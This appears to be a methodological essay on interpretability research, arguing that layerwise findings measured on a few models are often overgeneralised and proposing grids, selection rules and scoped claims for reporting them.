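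How easily the tools found the behaviour still varied widely. The activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the behaviour in 41% of tests on average, but in only 11% for variants made by the seventh method. The figure was 16% for new models that the researchers trained to learn each behaviour from a variant's outputs. Logit lens results varied too, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour and the tool. Ordinary training noise is an unlikely explanation, because the results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training for the cake behaviour with three different orderings of the data.

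The OLMo variants share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training, and they behave similarly on the planted topic, yet interpretability tools give very different results for them. The differences in the rest of their training can therefore change what researchers find inside a model. Training differs far more between two families such as Pythia and Qwen2.5, so it is risky to assume that a difference between their results comes from architecture.

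The study has its own confounds. The training methods often used different data. For the submarine behaviour, changing only the source of the data also changed the scores, so some of the differences between methods may come from the data. The cake behaviour was hard to detect in general, so its scores were low and the order of the data could make little difference to them. All three orderings also started from the same trained model, and results might vary more across separate pretraining runs.

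Szablewski and colleagues also found that switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods produced the most detectable behaviours, and they attribute this to model architecture. But this part of their study compares only two families, which also differ in training data and recipe, so the result shows that the ranking depends on the base model but not why.

A comparison within one family can isolate a cause better than a comparison between families, but it shows the effect only in that family. Vicidomini's data include two comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In Qwen2.5-3B, tuning barely changed the arrangement of truth directions, and the two versions agreed at 0.983. In Gemma 2 2B they agreed at 0.882, and the tuned version also became the outlier among all 14 models. A researcher with only the Qwen pair would have concluded that instruction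 tuning has little effect on the arrangement. Repeating the comparison in more families would show which result is more common. Each new family would add a nearly independent comparison, whereas another size of Qwen would add much less.

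## Reporting results when only part of the roster was measured

A new model family adds evidence about layers only if researchers measure its layers. Testing behaviour requires only a model's outputs, so many studies test every model they name but run the slower layerwise analysis on a few. For example, if a study tests the behaviour of eleven models and probes three of them layer by layer, its abstract can truthfully mention eleven models, but its layerwise claims are based on only three.

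### What three measurements show about eleven models

If a study measures three of the eleven models on its roster and all three show pattern X, then between 3 and 11 models on the roster show it. If only two of the three show X, the range is 2 to 10, so the claim that all eleven show it is false. In general, if a study names *N* models, measures *n* of them and finds X in *k*, the number with X is at least *k* and at most *k* + (*N* − *n*). This range assumes only that the measurements are right.

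The limits on an average over the full roster are very wide. If the three measured models peak at relative depths 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, their average is 0.57. The other eight could peak anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average over all eleven could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.88.

Researchers can narrow the range by drawing the three models at random. There are 165 ways to choose three models from eleven. If *K* of the eleven have X, the probability that all three drawn models have it is

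(number of ways to choose 3 models from *K*) / 165.

This probability is 0.6% if *K* is 3, 2.4% if it is 4 and 6.1% if it is 5. The first two values are below 5%, so the 95% lower bound on *K* is 5 of 11. The next table gives the same calculation for larger measured subsets.

| Models measured, all showing X | Certain minimum | 95% lower bound after a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
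| 4 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| 8 | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Measuring a fourth model raises the lower bound by two, but a single exception can cancel the benefit of drawing models at random. If two of the three drawn models show X, the lower bound is 2, which we already knew from counting them.

The bound of 5 of 11, or 45%, is higher than the 37% for an open-ended population because the three measured models make up a sizeable part of the roster. It applies only to the eleven named models.

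No such bound holds if the researchers picked the three models because the effect was strong in them. Suppose X is present in only three of the eleven models, and those three also show the strongest behavioural effect. Researchers who probe the top three will always find X in all of them, whereas a random draw of three models would have a 1 in 165 chance of doing so. Finding X in all three is therefore no evidence that any other model has it, and the lower bound stays at 3.

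Readers can sometimes tell from the behavioural results whether researchers chose the measured models for their performance. Three models drawn at random from eleven have a 1 in 165 chance of being the top three, so if the measured models are exactly the top three, the researchers probably chose them for their rank. Behavioural results can't replace the missing layer profiles, though, since two models can do the same thing at different depths.

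Unreported negative results also change the range. If researchers probe six of eleven models, find X in three and publish only those three, readers will calculate that 3 to 11 models have X, when the correct range is 3 to 8.

### Coverage in five studies

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the eleven-and-three example. The researchers tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks to compare tasks that mainly require recalling facts with tasks that mainly require reasoning. They trained layer-by-layer probes on three models and computed layer profiles across all 24 benchmarks for one.

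Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) released investigations of unexpected behaviour in five models but tested interpretability tools mainly on two. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, 2026) applied their analyses to all five models on their roster but put most of the results in an appendix. The table adds two studies from earlier sections.

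| Study | Models named | Measurement | Models measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | 25 | Word probes in English | 19 |
| Li and Subramani | 25 | Word probes in each other language | 6 |
| Li and Subramani | 25 | Principal components by layer | 16 |
| Li and Subramani | 25 | Probes at training checkpoints | 2 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | up to 36 | DoLa | 10 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | up to 36 | Task vectors | about 29 |
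| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Probes by layer | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Layer profile on all benchmarks | 1 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 5 | Interpretability tools, main tests | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | Location of attention heads by function | 5 |

Wang and colleagues say they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the full profiles because it has open weights and is small enough to run on everything. They added a Llama and an OLMo model to the probing to reduce the risk that the patterns were specific to one family. Neither reason depends on the results. But they used the added models only for the probing and a related comparison of answer representations, on four of the 24 benchmarks, so we don't know whether the full profiles would look similar in Llama or OLMo.

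Li and Subramani excluded five models from the English probes because each had trained on a single language other than English. That rule leaves 20 of the 25 models, but they report results for 19. For each of the other five languages they used six models: four versions of Qwen2.5, the multilingual model mT5, and a small model trained only on that language. If results from models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8, these six count as about 2.3 independent models. Comparing the average over 19 models in English with the average over six in Turkish would mix differences between languages with differences between models. A fairer comparison would use the same four Qwen models, mT5 and the matching single-language model for each language.

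The researchers claimed that models learn both word properties early in training. This was one of their broadest claims, but they based it on their smallest subset of models, having examined training checkpoints from only OLMo 2 and Pythia. They later dropped the claim for word identity.

In the steering retest, "up to 36 models" refers to the function vector test, the largest of the three. For task vectors, Da Silva and colleagues left out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which account for seven models on their list, so about 29 remained.

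### Five models with every box ticked

Results can hide differences between models even when every model was measured. Zhang and colleagues studied which layers turn particular words into abstract rules. They recorded the size of each attention head's output at every generated token, then compared the heads in pairs to give each head two scores. The first measures how much a head combines with another to carry information that neither carries alone. The second measures how much it preserves information that both already carry.

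In Qwen3-8B, their main case, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The main text shows the effect of removing heads in a different model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, where accuracy on mathematical word problems fell most when they removed the combining heads first. A summary table gives all five models a tick for each of three results: the layer pattern, the representation of rules, and the effect of removing heads.

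The profiles in the appendix vary more than the fifteen ticks suggest. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the combining heads are in the early to middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they alternate with preserving heads, and in Gemma they spread over a broad, noisy region. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern because the combining heads are concentrated away from the outermost layers, but they don't specify how many layers count as outermost. If only the first and last layers do, 34 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B would satisfy the criterion, and almost any model would get a tick.

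They also write that removing combining heads "typically" does more damage than removing random ones, so there may be exceptions that a tick can't show. Some of the Gemma figures are labeled with the name of the base model, but the text beside them discusses the instruction-tuned version, so readers can't be sure which one the researchers measured.

These results support the claim that heads that combine information tend to lie somewhere inside the stack. They support much less strongly the interpretation Zhang and colleagues prefer, that the models share a middle stage. Each model's map of heads is also based on only ten word problems.

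### Reasons for missing measurements

Researchers who lack computing power mostly leave out large models. In the function-vector test, Da Silva and colleagues used about as many GPU hours on nine larger models as on 27 smaller ones, and the larger models needed more powerful chips. Suppose three of the eleven models in the example are too large to run, and researchers draw three at random from the other eight. If all three drawn models show X, the lower bound is that 4 of those 8 show it. This bound doesn't cover the large models, which may differ because of their size, so the claim should include the range of sizes that the researchers measured.

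Limited computing power can also leave a measurement missing for every model. Li and Subramani didn't train random forests to identify dictionary forms, because thousands of possible answers would have required too much computation. This gap doesn't favour any model over another. But random forests had given different results from the other two classifiers on inflection, so they might have complicated the result for dictionary forms too.

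Studies that rely on trained interpretability tools tend to cover only popular models, because someone has to train the tools for each model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and had it predict whether a change to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B-IT. The result was similar with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in a further check on a reasoning model. Using three agents makes it less likely that the result is due to one agent using the tools badly, but a claim about interpreting language models depends on the number of target models, which the extra agents don't increase.

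Software failures can exclude models systematically, because the same incompatibility often affects every model with a particular design. Da Silva and colleagues left two families out of the task-vector test because versions of the Hugging Face software differed in how they handled caching and tokenisation. One of the omitted families was Gemma 2, the family that had stood out under the logit lens.

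The gap affects one of Da Silva and colleagues' more positive results. They report that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the models they tested with 13 billion parameters or more. They tested function vectors on nine models of that size, including Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 13B, which were left out of the task-vector test. Task vectors therefore work on between seven and nine of the nine. Gemma 2 27B is a plausible exception, because function vectors worked especially badly on it. In a footnote, the researchers say that both excluded families followed similar trends to the others with function vectors, but their detailed results support this better for OLMo 2 than for Gemma 2.

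Some models are missing because the measurement would make no sense for them. Li and Subramani used only models trained on Turkish to study Turkish. Researchers who want to know how a model solves a task may likewise probe only the models that can solve it. Both rules are legitimate, but each limits the findings to models that meet it.

Selecting models based on the result biases a study most, because the measured models then differ from the others in the property being studied. To correct this, researchers have to go back and measure models they had passed over, since using more prompts or a better probe won't help.

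### A grid of models and measurements

Researchers can show every gap in a table with one row for each model and one column for each measurement. Here are six rows of such a table for the eleven-model study, with invented results. The peaks are relative depths.

| Model | Task accuracy | Probe peak | Patching peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, 8B | 81% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Family B, 7B | 77% | 0.48 | No effect at any layer |
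| Family C, 4B | 69% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Family A, 70B | 90% | Not run: too large | Not run: too large |
| Family D, 9B | 74% | Failed: software error | Failed: software error |
| Family B, 1B | 58% | Not drawn | Not drawn |

A blank or a dash could mean either "no effect at any layer", which is a result, or "not run", which means there is no result. The grid also shows that the claim about probes rests on three models and the claim about patching rests on two positive results out of three.

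A complete report would contain five things:

1. *The grid.* It names the exact version of every model, including whether it is a base or instruction-tuned version, and gives the number of test items behind each column. It has one row per trained model. Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 model instances, but this counts every saved checkpoint, and 1,314 of them come from just 18 training runs.
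2. *The selection rule.* For example, "we excluded models above 30 billion parameters and drew three of the remaining eight at random". The researchers should fix the rule before they see any layer profiles. They may prefer to choose very different models deliberately, which is a harder test of whether a finding is general, but they then can't calculate a 95% bound.
3. *Results for each model.* A number or a curve is better than a tick. If the researchers do use ticks, they should say in advance what result would have earned a cross.
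4. *Failures and exclusions.* Michaelov and colleagues do this well. They state that one group of GPT-2 models has five seeds at each of two sizes, that they used four, and where they give the reason. They also identify the single checkpoint that made one of their confidence intervals unusually wide.
5. *The population.* The researchers say which other models they expect the finding to cover, and why.

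If the software fails on a sampled model, researchers can report the failure and draw another model. The bound then applies only to models on which the software works.

### Constraints on generality

Psychologists have a format for the last item. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, observed that few psychology papers identify their target population, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They proposed that every empirical paper include a statement identifying and justifying its target populations. The statement should cover participants, materials, procedure and any dependence on the historical moment. Other researchers would then know what counts as a direct replication and which limits they could test next.

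For a layerwise finding, the participants are the models, the materials are the prompts, and the procedure is the probe, lens or patching method. The historical moment matters because new models come out so often. A statement for the eleven-model study might read:

*We expect the probe result to hold for causal transformers of 1 to 30 billion parameters trained mainly on English. We have no evidence about larger models. The result may depend on our use of a linear probe. We have no reason to think that it depends on the topic of the prompts.*

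This is a prediction about models that nobody has measured. If a 7-billion-parameter causal model trained on English lacks the pattern, the prediction is wrong, and the researchers can't defend it by saying that they meant only their three models. If a 400-billion-parameter model lacks it, the result shows that the pattern doesn't extend to all larger models, a question the researchers had left open.

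NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, asks for something similar in the checklist that accompanies each paper. The 2025 version includes an item on whether the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope. It also has an item on limitations, where researchers should consider how far their claims reach, for example if they tested an approach on only a few datasets or with only a few runs. This item is broad enough to cover testing on only a few models, but the examples don't mention it. A team with three models, forty datasets and ten runs could easily answer the item without thinking about models. Adding "or on a few models" to the examples would fix this.

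### Generic wording

"Language models encode syntax in their middle layers" is a generic sentence, which describes a kind without saying how many of its members the description fits. A generic can be true with few exceptions or many. "Birds fly" counts as true although penguins don't, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" counts as true although most mosquitoes don't. So one contrary model doesn't clearly refute a generic claim about language models, and it is also unclear how many agreeing models would support it.

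DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined the titles, abstracts and highlights of 1,149 psychology articles from 11 journals. They found at least one generic statement of results in 89% of them. Studies with larger samples were no more likely to use generics, so readers could not infer the amount of evidence from the wording. In further experiments, readers judged findings to be more important and more general when the wording was generic. These articles were about people, and the effect on readers of interpretability papers may differ, but interpretability researchers are presumably just as tempted to use generic wording.

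Li and Subramani provide a sentence to practise on. They conclude that the patterns they found are "general properties of transformer models". Applied to word identity, the claim would be:

*Concentrating word identity in the early layers is a general property of transformer models.*

The first step is to replace the kind with the models that the researchers measured:

*In 19 transformer models, word identity is concentrated in the early layers.*

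The second step is to replace the interpretation with the measurement, because "concentrated" depends on the choice of probe:

*In 19 transformer models, a linear classifier identified a word's dictionary form best in the earliest layers.*

The third step is to add the expected population as a separate claim:

*In all 19 models that we probed in English, a linear classifier identified a word's dictionary form best in the earliest layers, and we expect the same in other transformers of up to 8 billion parameters.*

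The 8-billion-parameter limit is the size of the largest model on the roster. The results for each of the other five languages come from six models, so they need a separate sentence.

### The cost of qualification

Many researchers would object that sentences like these make useful findings hard to notice. The original sentence has 14 words and the last version has 36, and abstracts have word limits. If readers find generic claims more important, a team that writes carefully may get less attention than one that doesn't. A bold claim also gives other researchers something to argue against, which can benefit science.

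The objection is right about hedges that carry no information. Michaelov and colleagues write that learning in language models "may follow a similar trajectory irrespective of model details". The word "may" adds caution but doesn't tell readers which details the researchers varied. They varied architecture, training text and size, and naming these would make the claim clearer and easier to test. A paper full of "may", "suggests" and "potentially" is tiring to read and still doesn't tell readers how many models the researchers measured.

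Stating the number of models, by contrast, takes little space. The version after the second step has 17 words, three more than the original, and would fit in any abstract. The expected population can go in the discussion, and the gaps can go in the grid. According to the NeurIPS checklist, reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations, though some may not follow the instruction.

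Researchers can still make bold claims. They can predict that a pattern holds in every transformer, as long as they present this as a prediction and report separately that they have seen it in three. Such a prediction is easier to refute than a generic sentence, because a single valid counterexample would refute it.
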